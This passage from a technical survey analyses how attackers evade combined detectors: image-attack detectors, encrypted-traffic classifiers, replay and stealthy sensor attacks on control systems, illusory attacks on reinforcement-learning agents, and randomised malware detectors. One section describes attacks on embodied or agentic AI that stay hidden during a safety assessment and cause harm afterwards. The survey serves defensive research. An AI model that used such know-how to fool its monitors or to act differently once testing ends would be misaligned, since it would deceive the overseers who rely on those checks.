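| Recovery testing alone | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Logit-layer testing alone | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| Both combined | 80.8% | 68.5% |

Against the first search, the combination is far better than either score alone. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also stops about twice as many attacks as either one. But against the direct search, recovery testing does better alone than in the combination. It would even have stopped 78.8% of the attacks aimed at the combination, which stopped only 68.5% of them.

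The fusion rule may explain part of this. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, recovery testing alone raises an alarm on any score above the median for normal pictures. If the two scores are independent on normal pictures, the combination raises an alarm only when the sum of their squares exceeds about 1.39. An attack that leaves the recovery score half a standard deviation above its median and the other score at its median therefore raises an alarm with recovery testing alone but not with the combination. As in the previous section, the weaker score accounts for some of the allowed false alarms.

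Yun and colleagues also measured whether the attacker's goals conflict. On 1,000 pictures that already fooled the classifier, they compared the direction of change that would fool it more strongly with the direction that would lower each detector score. Fooling the classifier conflicted with lowering the recovery score in 99.8% of cases. Lowering one detector score had no consistent effect on the other. The attacker's difficulty therefore came mainly from having to fool the classifier while passing the recovery test, and much less from any conflict between the two tests.

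When they paired the detector with a classifier trained to resist altered pictures, the direct search failed on more than 93% of pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Much of the improvement probably comes from the classifier, because a picture it still classifies correctly counts as a failed attack. A rival detector, BEYOND, stopped 19.5% of attacks on its own and 93.2% with a classifier of this kind, at a false-alarm rate of 25%. A stronger search might still find evasions for the pictures on which these attacks failed. A 2022 theoretical result by Tramèr, covered in the next section, is another reason to be cautious about unusually good detection results.

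The results were very different in a test where the attacker didn't target the detector. The attacker could only query the classifier, up to 1,000 times per picture. The attack failed on 97.6% of pictures with the detector in place, compared with 5.5% without it. This result is relevant to operators whose attackers can't learn about the detector, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work if its details leaked.

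### Forging two kinds of evidence

The image detectors all read the same pixels, so an attacker can change the evidence for all of them at once. Detectors that read different kinds of data may force the attacker to forge more. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) tests this on the encrypted traffic that intruders use to control a compromised computer. A detector can't read the contents of this traffic, but it can still read the metadata.

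The researchers used 17,577 connections from 62 recordings of incidents involving Cobalt Strike, a tool that intruders often use. One set of features, or view, described the connection's behaviour, such as the size and timing of its packets. The other described the opening exchange in which the two computers agree on encryption. They trained classifiers on connections labelled malicious or normal, so these aren't strictly anomaly detectors, but we can still ask whether they miss the same attacks.

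The researchers simulated forgery by replacing features of each malicious connection with those of a randomly chosen normal one. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious connections caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Forging the behaviour features reduced the score of the classifier that used them from 0.856 to 0.077. The score of the classifier for the opening exchange fell similarly when its features were forged. Forging only one classifier's features did not affect the other classifier.

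A classifier trained on both views kept some of its ability when the attacker forged either one. When the attacker forged both, every version's score fell to about 0.07. Combining the views increased the number of features the attacker had to forge from 15 to 54, but the attack still worked.

This simulated attacker copied normal values perfectly into 54 of the 82 features in the combined view. The test left the other 28 unchanged, and most of these, such as connection duration, are harder to forge. A real intruder might not manage such a perfect copy, and some of the copied combinations might be impossible in real traffic. But the simulated attacker didn't know the classifier. An attacker who did could look for the features that matter most to it and might need to forge far fewer than 54.

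The number of features is also a poor measure of the burden on the attacker. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues estimate that an intruder can forge the opening exchange in minutes by editing configuration files. Changing the connection's behaviour slows it down, uses bandwidth and makes it less reliable. The second view therefore burdens an attacker who previously had to forge only the opening exchange much more than one who was already disguising the behaviour.

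Classifiers trained on the two views also made many of the same errors before anyone forged anything. Depending on the pair of classifiers, both were wrong on 14% to 17% of connections, and no rule for combining their answers could correct these cases. The best combination raised the F1 score by only 0.022 over the best single classifier. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier trained on both views caught 13.2% of malicious connections, and a combination that averaged the outputs of four classifiers caught none.

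### Several attacks at once

An attacker who knows nothing about the detectors can still try several standard attacks and hope that one evades them. Granese and colleagues tested their minimax mixture, described in the previous section, against this kind of attacker. They altered each picture in several ways and discarded the versions that didn't fool the classifier. The detector succeeded on a picture only if it caught all the remaining versions.

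The mixture combined four small neural networks, each trained on a different kind of attack. These networks had very different weaknesses. One network's accuracy fell to 0% on one attack, while the others did poorly on a second. The mixture did well on both. It generally did better than its members, though it sometimes fell slightly short of the best one.

Granese and colleagues compared the mixture with NSS, a single detector that looks for unnatural statistics in a picture. The table gives the AUROC of each on small photographs. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks an altered picture as more suspicious than a normal one, and guessing would score 50%.

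| Attacks | NSS | Mixture of four |
|---|---|---|
| 13 attacks at once, medium changes | 9.4% | 88.9% |
| 12 attacks at once, larger changes | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| 4 attacks at once, small total changes | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| One attack that minimises the change | 56.4% | 53.4% |

The first row shows how missing one attack can ruin a detector's overall score. Tested on each attack separately, NSS scored at least 99% on twelve of the thirteen, but only 9.4% on the one that tries random changes. Its score against all thirteen together was also 9.4%, because a detector has to catch every version. The mixture scored 91.2% on the random-change attack and only slightly lower against all thirteen together.

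The last two rows show the limit of the mixture. All four of its members read the classifier's output and were trained on attacks that made fairly large changes to the input, so they may share a blind spot for small ones. On the attack that minimises the change, the mixture scored 53.4%, little better than guessing. When Granese and colleagues added feature squeezing as a fifth detector, the score rose to 86.4%. Adding NSS instead raised it only to 54.1%. A new detector helps most when it covers the blind spot the others share, even if it isn't the strongest detector overall. But feature squeezing is one of the defences that He and colleagues evaded, so this improvement may not hold against an attacker who accounts for the added detector.

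Granese and colleagues also tried attacks that targeted the classifier together with either one detector at a time or all four at once. The mixture did better when the attacker targeted a single detector, because the other three could still help detect the attack. It did worst against attacks that gave evading the detectors the smallest weight tested. Granese and colleagues tried no weights between that one and zero, so a stronger attack may be possible.

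## Is there a limit that no combination of tests can pass?

Any set of tests on the same data, together with the fusion rule that combines them, is a single test, because it takes in the data and either raises an alarm or doesn't. A limit on every possible test therefore applies to every combination, regardless of how many tests it includes or how they work.

### The best possible test

Let y be all the data the detectors read, from every sensor and over the whole period. Suppose y follows the probability distribution P in normal operation and Q under a particular attack. The likelihood ratio Q(y)/P(y) is how many times more probable y is under the attack than in normal operation. If a test raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the attack more often.

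Even this test makes errors, because some data could come from either source. Suppose a sensor reads low, medium or high with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% in normal operation, and 20%, 40% and 40% under attack. A test that raises an alarm only when the reading is high has a false-alarm rate of 10% and misses 60% of attacks. The two error rates total 70%, and no test has a lower total. In general, the lowest total is the sum, over all possible data, of the smaller of the two probabilities (here 20% + 40% + 10%).

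That sum is hard to compute for a long series of readings, so engineers often use relative entropy instead. This is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on fusion rules, and here it is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under attack:

KL = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)).

It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it adds up over independent steps. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use it to bound the errors of every detector:

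false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(1 − exp(−KL)).

The right-hand side is always at least ½·exp(−KL), which is easier to work with.

Suppose an attack adds 0.01 to the relative entropy at each independent step. After 100 steps the total is 1, so the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.18. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, every combination of tests misses at least 17% of such attacks. After 1,000 steps the total is 10 and the bound is about 0.00002, too small to guarantee that tests will miss a meaningful share of attacks.

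The real miss rate can be much higher than the bound. If the noise follows a bell curve, an attack that shifts every residual by 0.14 standard deviations adds 0.01 to the KL divergence per step. The best test for this attack averages the residuals. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it misses 82% of the attacks after 100 steps and 1.6% after 1,000.

The best test also depends on Q, which a defender rarely knows, so combining tests can still help. But adding tests can't create evidence that the data don't contain, because the relative entropy of any scores computed from the data never exceeds that of the data.

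### Matching one test at a time is not enough

If attacked and normal data have the same distribution, the relative entropy is zero, and the false-alarm rate and missed-attack rate add up to at least 1. No detector then raises alarms more often under attack than in normal operation, so none does better than raising alarms at random.

To get this protection, an attacker has to match the joint distribution, meaning how the values occur together across sensors and over time. Suppose a tank has two float switches that always agree, and each reads "high" half the time. An attacker replaces both signals with independent coin flips. Each switch still reads "high" half the time, so a test of either one alone finds nothing. But the switches now disagree half the time, so a test that compares them over ten readings misses the attack only about once in a thousand times.

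Complementary tests exploit this difficulty. Each checks a different aspect of the joint distribution, so an attacker who adjusts the data to pass one test may disturb an aspect that another checks.

For a control system that monitors residuals from a Kalman filter, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, split the evidence into two parts. Normal residuals in their model are independent and follow a bell curve. The relative entropy that an attack adds at step n is

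I(past residuals; residual n) + D(residual n ‖ normal residual).

The first term is the mutual information between a residual and the earlier ones, which grows if past residuals help predict the next. The second is the relative entropy of a single residual, which grows if the residuals become too large or off-centre. A constant shift of 0.14 standard deviations adds about 0.01 per step to the second term. A correlation of 0.14 between successive residuals adds the same amount to the first, even if each residual looks normal on its own.

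The three-test monitor for a single sensor covers the first term with its runs test and the second with its magnitude and Wilcoxon tests. The attacker described earlier, who matches the usual residual sizes, can still pass all three with an average residual of 0.27σ. Over 100 residuals, that is 2.7 standard errors from zero, so a test of the average would catch the attack at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attacker could then lower the average to just under 0.2σ to avoid this test, and a longer window would lower that limit further.

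### How long can a harmful attack stay hidden?

Bai and colleagues use relative entropy to measure how well an attack evades all detectors. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector's detection rate ever exceeds its false-alarm rate. It is ε-stealthy if no detector can keep catching a fixed share of attacks while its false-alarm rate falls faster than about exp(−εk) over k steps. An ε-stealthy attack has a long-run relative entropy of at most ε per step, and the converse holds if the attack's long-run averages converge.

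They then calculated how much harm such an attack can do. Their attacker replaces the commands that a controller sends to its equipment, but the sensor readings remain genuine. The harm is the extra error in the controller's prediction of those readings. If d is the extra mean squared error for one sensor, measured in units of the normal residual variance, its largest possible value satisfies

d − ln(1 + d) = 2ε.

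For ε = 0.01, d is about 0.21, and for ε = 0.0001 it is about 0.02, so an attacker who accepts a tenth of the harm can continue about a hundred times as long before leaving the same total evidence. If ε is zero, so is d, so a strictly stealthy attack does no harm of this kind. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) also measures stealth by relative entropy, and derives formulas for the trade-off from the signals' power spectra, which describe how strongly the signals vary at each frequency.

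An attack can remain ε-stealthy forever and still be caught. With ε = 0.01, its total relative entropy reaches 10 after 1,000 steps, and a good detector may well have caught it by then. Khazraei and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which no detector's detection rate ever exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. An attack meets this condition if its total relative entropy never exceeds ln(1/(1 − ε²)), which is about 0.0001 for ε = 0.01.

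If the system is unstable without its controller, an attacker who falsifies the sensors can meet even this strict condition and still do unlimited harm. Suppose the system has a single state that is disturbed by random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and moves 10% further from its target at each step unless the controller corrects it. The attacker subtracts 0.01 from the first sensor report and increases the subtracted amount by 10% at each step, the same rate at which the system would amplify a real error.

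After the first step, the reports follow the same rules as those of a normal system. The controller steers the reported state back to its target while the true state drifts away. After 100 steps, the two states are about 138 units apart. But only the first false report adds evidence, so the total relative entropy stays at 0.00005 however long the attack lasts. No detector that reads these reports can have a detection rate more than 0.7 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

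Khazraei and colleagues prove a general version for vehicles and other systems that steer by cameras as well as ordinary sensors. This kind of attack works better when the system is more unstable on its own and its controller normally returns it to its target faster. The attacker must know how the system behaves and falsify every reading the detector uses. In a nonlinear system, the attacker also needs a good estimate of the true state to hide this well. One accurate sensor outside the attacker's control would reveal the deviation, but only because it supplies new data.

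### Illusory attacks on learning agents

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) trained attackers to use this kind of deception against reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The attacker falsifies what the agent observes. An ε-illusory attack reduces the agent's reward as much as possible while keeping the relative entropy between normal and attacked sequences of observations and actions at or below ε. In a perfect illusory attack, this relative entropy is zero.

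They measure relative entropy in the opposite direction, averaging over normal data instead of attacked data. The bound ½·exp(−KL) holds either way, but they use a sharper one. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, then

α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ KL.

For a relative entropy of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives a miss rate of at least 35%, about twice the figure from the simpler bound.

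A one-step example shows what perfect concealment costs the attacker. The agent starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 the rest of the time, and has to choose the right action for the state it sees. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent now sees state 1 two-thirds of the time. The perfect illusory attacker always lies about state 1 but lies about state 2 only half the time. The agent then sees state 1 a third of the time, as usual, and its expected reward is 1/6. (The rewards differ between the states, so this isn't simply the share of right choices.)

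Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested attacks on four simulated control tasks, including CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The detector had learned from normal runs, and the researchers set its false-alarm rate to about 3% per run. The table shows the agent's average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs that the detector flagged. The conventional SA-MDP attack and the ε-illusory attack had the same limit on the size of their changes, while the perfect illusory attack could make larger ones.

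| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect illusory attack shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, then a realistic simulation of what would follow from the agent's actions. The agent's actions steer the simulation while the real system follows a different course. The attack set off the alarm about as often as normal operation did, as the theory predicts. The harm varied widely, though, and on Hopper the agent kept about 70% of its normal reward.

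The ε-illusory results are weaker evidence of a general limit. The experimenters adjusted ε to the sensitivity of this detector, so another detector might do better. On HalfCheetah, the attack set off no alarms in 200 runs, which is itself unusual, since this would happen only about 0.2% of the time in normal operation.

The experimenters also showed short videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten graduate students and asked whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. The students marked 34% of normal clips as different, compared with 32% of clips with ε-illusory attacks and more than 80% of clips with conventional attacks. The clips were very short (ten frames for CartPole) and the group was small, so the study can't rule out a modest ability to recognise illusory attacks.

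### Attacks that wait until the test is over

An attacker who can't hide harm indefinitely may only need to hide it during a safety assessment. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no assessment can find an attack that reproduces the complete joint distribution of normal observations throughout the assessment. This is true even if the assessor chooses each test based on earlier results or makes secret random choices. Matching only the overall rate of failures would not be enough for the attacker, as with the float switches.

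The theorem doesn't apply to data that arrive after the assessment, when harmful behaviour may leave evidence. In one of Singh's experiments, continued monitoring with the power to permanently revoke approval cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. The attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current score. Revocation also reduced the number of tasks the system carried out, which may explain part of the improvement.

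### Is detecting an altered picture easier than classifying it?

The image detectors in the previous section face a different kind of limit. Researchers had widely assumed that it is easier to detect an altered picture than to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is at most a factor of two in the size of the alteration, if computing time is unlimited. (The final version appeared in 2022.)

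Take a classifier that can also raise an alarm. It is robust on a picture at distance r if it classifies the original correctly without an alarm and, for every altered version within distance r, either gives the right answer or raises an alarm. Tramèr turns it into an ordinary classifier, which must always answer, as follows:

1. Run the system on the altered picture. If it raises no alarm, use its answer.
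2. If it raises an alarm, search all pictures within distance r/2 of the altered one for a picture that raises no alarm, and use the answer for that picture.

Suppose the attacker changed the picture by at most r/2. The search must succeed, because the original picture is within r/2 of the changed one and raises no alarm. Any picture the search finds is within r/2 of the changed one, and so within r of the original. The system is robust at distance r, so its answer for that picture must be right. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance r/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

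The search would take far too long in practice, but the construction needs no extra training data. A claim about a detector therefore implies a claim about a classifier, which anyone can compare with the best classifiers known. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9 on small photographs, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%.

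The list includes the detector by Raghuram and colleagues that combined p-values across a network's layers. On small photographs, it reportedly missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks at a distance of 4, with a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. The classifier also got 5% of normal pictures wrong. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%, while the best known classifier reached only 10% at a distance of 2. On handwritten digits, the test allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker could have turned one digit into another, so the tests must have missed much stronger attacks.

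A result like this doesn't prove that a detector's claim is false, because the detector might be a real breakthrough, in classification as well as detection. Slow classifiers might also be much more robust than fast ones, although Tramèr found little evidence of this and argued that a shortage of data is the more likely obstacle to robustness. Anyone who checks a new detector this way should compare it with current classifiers, because the best results have changed since 2022.

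The theorem does not rule out detectors that withstand alterations up to twice as large as those a classifier can withstand. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance r/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at distance r, though this detector may reject more normal pictures. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, and a detector had 37% against changes of up to 8.

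The proof requires a measure of distance in which the combined size of two small changes is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which cover part of a picture, doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also doesn't limit a detector that checks the picture against a separate source of information, because the construction assumes that the picture is the system's only input.

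## What makes it costly to evade several detectors at once?

Because an attacker who knows every detector can treat them all as one, extra detectors make evasion costly only if they pose a problem that knowledge alone doesn't solve. Four kinds of protection can survive disclosure of the design:

- The defender compares the data with information the attacker doesn't control, such as a second sensor or a trusted record.
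- The detectors make conflicting demands, so that lowering one score raises another or reduces the harm.
- The defender makes a random choice after the attacker has committed to a manipulation.
- The defender probes the system by changing something and checking whether the data respond as they should.

### Information the attacker doesn't control

Knowing that a second sensor exists doesn't let an attacker change its readings. In an example from the previous section, an attacker subtracted 0.01 from a sensor report and increased the amount by 10% at each step, and no test of those reports could do much better than chance. Suppose a second sensor measures the same state, but so crudely that the defender can raise an alarm only when the two sensors differ by 5 units. The difference reaches 5 units after about 65 steps, so the defender catches the attack long before the error grows to 138 units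 at step 100. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have to keep the error below 5 units.

A trusted record works in a similar way. If the defender keeps a copy of past readings where the attacker can't overwrite it, the copy exposes any later change to those readings. But it doesn't show whether the readings were true when they were recorded.

This protection fails if the attacker gains control of the second source too, which is easier when the sources share a weak point. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of two sensors. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of controlling both is 1%. If both sensors accept the same password and the attacker has a 5% chance of stealing it, the chance of controlling both is at least 5%. Adding a third sensor with that password would still leave at least a 5% chance of controlling all three. The next section covers signed reports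 and conservation laws, which can make such sources harder to forge on drones.

### Conflicting requirements

Suppose an intruder wants to send 100 MB of stolen data out of a company's network. One detector raises an alarm when a connection carries more than 1 MB a minute, and another when a connection lasts more than an hour. Slowing the transfer to avoid the first alarm makes the connection last longer, so at most 60 MB can pass through one connection without an alarm. Knowing both thresholds therefore doesn't help an intruder who has to use a single connection, but one who can open two evades both detectors by sending 50 MB over each. This kind of conflict between detectors protects only against the manipulations that the defender has considered.

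A conflict between an attacker's goals may also slow the attacker down without stopping them. In the image tests by Yun and colleagues, fooling the classifier almost always conflicted with lowering one detector score, yet their best search still succeeded on most pictures. Two goals conflict when the best directions of change for them are more than 90 degrees apart. If they are 120 degrees apart, a change halfway between them still makes half as much progress towards each goal as the best change for that goal alone. Some small change can serve both goals unless the two directions are exactly opposite.

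*Trinetra.Q*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, relies on conflicting requirements to protect quantum computers. These machines make frequent errors, so they spread information over several physical parts and run checks that show where an error may have occurred. A program called a decoder works out the correction from the pattern of checks that fire, known as the syndrome. An attacker who alters the syndromes can make the decoder introduce errors instead.

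The monitor compares three statistics with their normal values: how often each check fires, how many checks fire on average, and how often two successive runs give the same syndrome. An attacker who makes one check fire more often changes the first two. If they suppress another check to compensate, the average number returns to normal, but two checks now fire at unusual rates. Repeatedly replaying an old syndrome changes the third statistic.

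As the first section described, none of the 60 attack policies in the designer's search evaded this monitor. But the search covered very little of what an attacker could do. All 60 policies flip check results in a targeted, balanced or spread-out pattern, at various rates. Four checks can produce 16 syndromes, so there are 16¹⁶ (about 18 billion billion) fixed rules for replacing each syndrome with another.

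A different kind of policy, delivering each syndrome one run late, should pass this monitor. The decoder receives the same syndromes in the same order, so all three statistics stay the same, but it corrects each run for the previous run's errors. This follows from how the monitor is defined, though measuring the harm would take an experiment. The designer's search is therefore evidence mainly of how the monitor fares against simple flipping attacks.

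Another detector in *Trinetra.Q* might catch the delay, because it checks results instead of syndromes. The defender hides test circuits with known answers among the real jobs. An attacker who tampers with every job also spoils the tests, so to avoid doing that, the attacker has to recognise which jobs are tests.

In a simulation, malicious code in the control software altered 3% of outputs. Checking each circuit separately missed this, because the check allowed deviations of 10% and the largest was 9.5%. Pooling the results of 40 test circuits, each run 4,096 times, gave a deviation of 49 standard errors. The detector still worked when the simulated attacker could recognise test circuits with about 90% accuracy, but it failed as the accuracy approached 99%.

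The protection therefore depends on how well the tests blend in. The simulation assumed the attacker's accuracy at recognising the tests and didn't measure it with an actual attacker. The defender must have another way to work out the test circuits' answers, and a circuit simple enough for that might stand out.

### Choosing a detector at random

Suppose a defender has two detectors but can run only one at a time. The attacker knows both detectors and has two attacks, each of which evades only one of them. If the defender always runs the same detector, the attacker always gets through. If the defender picks a detector by tossing a fair coin after the attacker has chosen an attack, either attack gets through half the time.

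| | Detector A runs | Detector B runs | Chance of passing with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | Passes | Caught | 50% |
| Attack 2 | Caught | Passes | 50% |
| Attack 3 | Passes | Passes | 100% |

With only the first two attacks, this is matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, Kallas (2025) analysed larger games between a defender who combines sensor reports and an attacker who controls some of the sensors. A stable pair of fixed strategies existed when 6 of 20 sensors were hostile, but not when 8 were, so in that case both sides had to randomise.

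The defender can sometimes do better than picking a detector with a fair coin. Suppose detector A misses attack 1, which does 10 units of harm when it passes, and detector B misses attack 2, which does 5. With a fair coin, the attacker chooses attack 1 and does 5 units of harm on average. If the defender instead runs A a third of the time and B the rest, both attacks do 3.3 units on average, which is the lowest maximum the defender can guarantee.

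If each attempt has a 50% chance of evading detection, ten independent attempts all succeed with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. This helps against attacks that must stay hidden throughout, such as malware that has to run through many checking periods. But if the attacker needs only one success and failures have no consequences, the attacker has the advantage, because at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time.

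The coin also doesn't help against attack 3, which evades both detectors. Suppose the first two attacks each do 10 units of harm when they pass, attack 3 does only 4, and the first alarm stops the attacker. An attacker who uses the first two gets one attempt through on average before being caught, for an average of 10 units of harm. Three attempts with attack 3 do 12 units.

Random choice also fails if the attacker can see which detector is running before choosing an attack. A defender who can run both detectors at once would catch attacks 1 and 2 every time, though probably with more false alarms.

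### Randomised malware detectors

*RHMD* (Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2017) applied random choice to malware detectors built into processors. These detectors classify programs by patterns such as the mix of instructions a program executes. They learned from 60% of a labelled collection of 3,000 malicious programs and 554 normal ones. Because they learned from labelled examples, they aren't strictly anomaly detectors, but an attacker can evade them in the same way.

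A fixed detector was easy to evade. The simulated attacker ran programs on a machine with a similar detector and used its decisions to train a copy. The attacker then used the copy to find harmless instructions that made a program look normal. Inserting one such instruction before every branch hid most malware from a simple linear detector and slowed the malware by only about 10%. Inserting instructions at random didn't help. A neural-network detector retrained on the altered malware caught it, but the attacker could copy and evade the new version too.

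They then built six detectors, using three kinds of features and two lengths of observation period, and switched between them at random. Malware altered to evade a copy of this system no longer escaped detection. Random switching loses some accuracy on ordinary malware, because the system is only as accurate as its detectors are on average.

The theoretical argument concerns how well an attacker can copy the system. If two detectors disagree on a share Δ of programs and a fair coin chooses between them, any fixed prediction is wrong half the time on those programs. Even a perfect learner therefore gets Δ/2 of the decisions wrong. Khasawneh and colleagues give a general bound for the smallest copying error:

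min over i of Σ pⱼΔᵢⱼ ≤ copying error ≤ 2 × (largest detector error rate).

The sum is over the detectors j other than i, pⱼ is the probability of choosing detector j, and Δᵢⱼ is the share of programs on which detectors i and j disagree. For two detectors with error rates of 10% and 20%, the paper gives a copying error between 15% and 40%. The lower figure assumes the detectors never make the same mistake, so they disagree on 30% of programs. If the worse detector makes all of the better one's mistakes, they disagree on only 10% and the copying error is 5%, so detectors with different weaknesses are harder to copy.

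The lower bound on error can fail with three or more detectors. Suppose three detectors are equally likely to be chosen, and each disagrees with the other two on a different 10% of programs. Copying one of them gives an error of 13.3%, which is the claimed minimum, but predicting the majority answer gives 10%. The experimenters measured an error of about 25% for the pool of six detectors.

However, an attacker doesn't need to predict the random choice if they can find a program that every detector accepts, like attack 3 in the game. Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the individual detectors can do this by evading them one after another, though the extra instructions slow the malware considerably. The paper excludes this attacker from its threat model, so its good results depend on keeping the detectors secret as well as on the random choice. Khasawneh and colleagues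 suggest drawing the pool of detectors from a much larger set and changing it over time.

A larger pool of detectors costs more to build. *Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) reports that a single detector with randomised decisions uses less storage, power and circuitry than an RHMD pool of two detectors. A pool of two is the cheapest version of RHMD, but not the most secure.

### When randomness only confuses the tester

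Random choice can make a system look safer than it is by interfering with the search for attacks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied systems that pick an image classifier at random for each picture. They measured robust accuracy, the share of altered pictures that the system still classifies correctly, averaged over the random choice.

Earlier tests had used a search that raises the average error score of all the classifiers. This search can miss easy attacks on a system that chooses a classifier at random. Suppose the attacker can move a picture by a distance of at most 1. Moving it 0.8 in one direction fools the first classifier, and moving it 0.8 at right angles to that fools the second. The search moves the picture diagonally, about 0.71 in each direction, and fools neither. Moving it 0.8 in either direction alone would fool the system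 half the time.

The search by Dbouk and Shanbhag takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't increase the system's average accuracy. They proved that if linear classifiers with two possible answers all classify a picture correctly, the search finds a change that fools at least one of them whenever such a change is allowed. The table shows how the search affects two systems trained on small photographs, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

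| System | Average search | One-at-a-time search |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, the second trained on attacks against the first | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Three classifiers trained to have different weaknesses | 43.4% | 14.9% |

The first classifier in the two-classifier system had a robust accuracy of 45.7% on its own. Randomisation lowered this by 5 percentage points, although it had appeared to raise it by 15. The system used the first classifier about 90% of the time, and 90% of 45.7% is 41.1%, so the result is close to what we would expect if the second classifier almost always failed. The randomised system also did worse than the single classifier in every other comparison of this kind, across five network designs and four datasets.

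The three-classifier system shows that detectors can remain vulnerable even when their weaknesses seem to overlap very little. Each classifier withstood about 87% of the attacks aimed at the others but none of those aimed at itself, and choosing among them at random didn't fix this. Random choice does help in the coin game, and these results don't refute that. They show that a defender has to measure the gain from random choice with an attack search suited to it, and compare the result with always using the best single detector.

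### Secret signals in the controls

An attacker can record a sensor's readings during normal operation and play them back later. Ahmed et al. (2022) explain in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* that the replayed readings are statistically identical to genuine ones while the system runs steadily, and that the attacker doesn't need to know how the system works. A detector that uses only the readings therefore has little evidence of the attack.

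In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a secret random signal to the controls. If an attacker replays recorded sensor readings, the readings show the system's response to an old signal instead of the current one. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues class this as active detection, along with moving target defences, which change the system's dynamics.

Suppose a sensor reports a single state, and the controller adds a secret signal e to its command at each step. The defender takes each report and subtracts what the previous report and the ordinary command predict. With an honest sensor, this leaves r = e + w, where w is the natural disturbance. With a dishonest one it leaves r = e + w + v, where v is the distortion. If e and w are independent and follow bell curves around zero with standard deviations σₑ and σ_w, the defender can check two long-run averages:

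average of r × e = σₑ²

average of r² = σₑ² + σ_w².

The first check requires the distortion v to be uncorrelated with the secret signal e. But a dishonest sensor sees only the sum e + w and can't tell how much of it is e. If v is uncorrelated with e, it must also be uncorrelated with the sum. The average of r² then equals σₑ² + σ_w² plus the average of v², so the second check requires the average of v² to be zero. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) proves results of this kind for more general systems. The argument holds even if the sensor knows everything except the values of e.

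A stronger signal exposes a replay sooner but disturbs the system more. If σ_w is 1 and σₑ is 0.1, the signal adds 1% to the variance of the disturbance, and the missing correlation takes about 900 readings to stand out by three standard errors. With σₑ at 0.5, it takes about 45 readings, but the signal adds 25% to the variance.

For linear systems, engineers can calculate both the detection performance and the loss of control performance exactly. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) proposes a way to weigh the two in nonlinear systems, where they are harder to calculate. *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) applies the method to the control of power generators. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies it to machines that steer by camera,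 using a learned model to predict how the images should change in response to the controls.

The method fails if the attacker can read the commands on their way to the equipment, because they can then simulate the right response. It can also fail without such a leak if the attacker subtracts a slowly growing amount from genuine readings, which leaves the response to the secret signal in place. The subtracted amount grows exactly as the system would amplify a real error, so v is nonzero only at the first step and its long-run average is zero, while the true state drifts ever further away. A secret signal therefore works well against replayed or invented readings, but a system that is unstable without its controller also needs an independent sensor.

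### Probing with a trusted set of sensors

*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) combines probing with independent sensors. The defender divides the sensors into a trusted set and a suspicious set, and the attacker may control any or all of the suspicious ones. The method assumes noise always stays within known limits, so the trusted readings confine the true state to a set of possible values.

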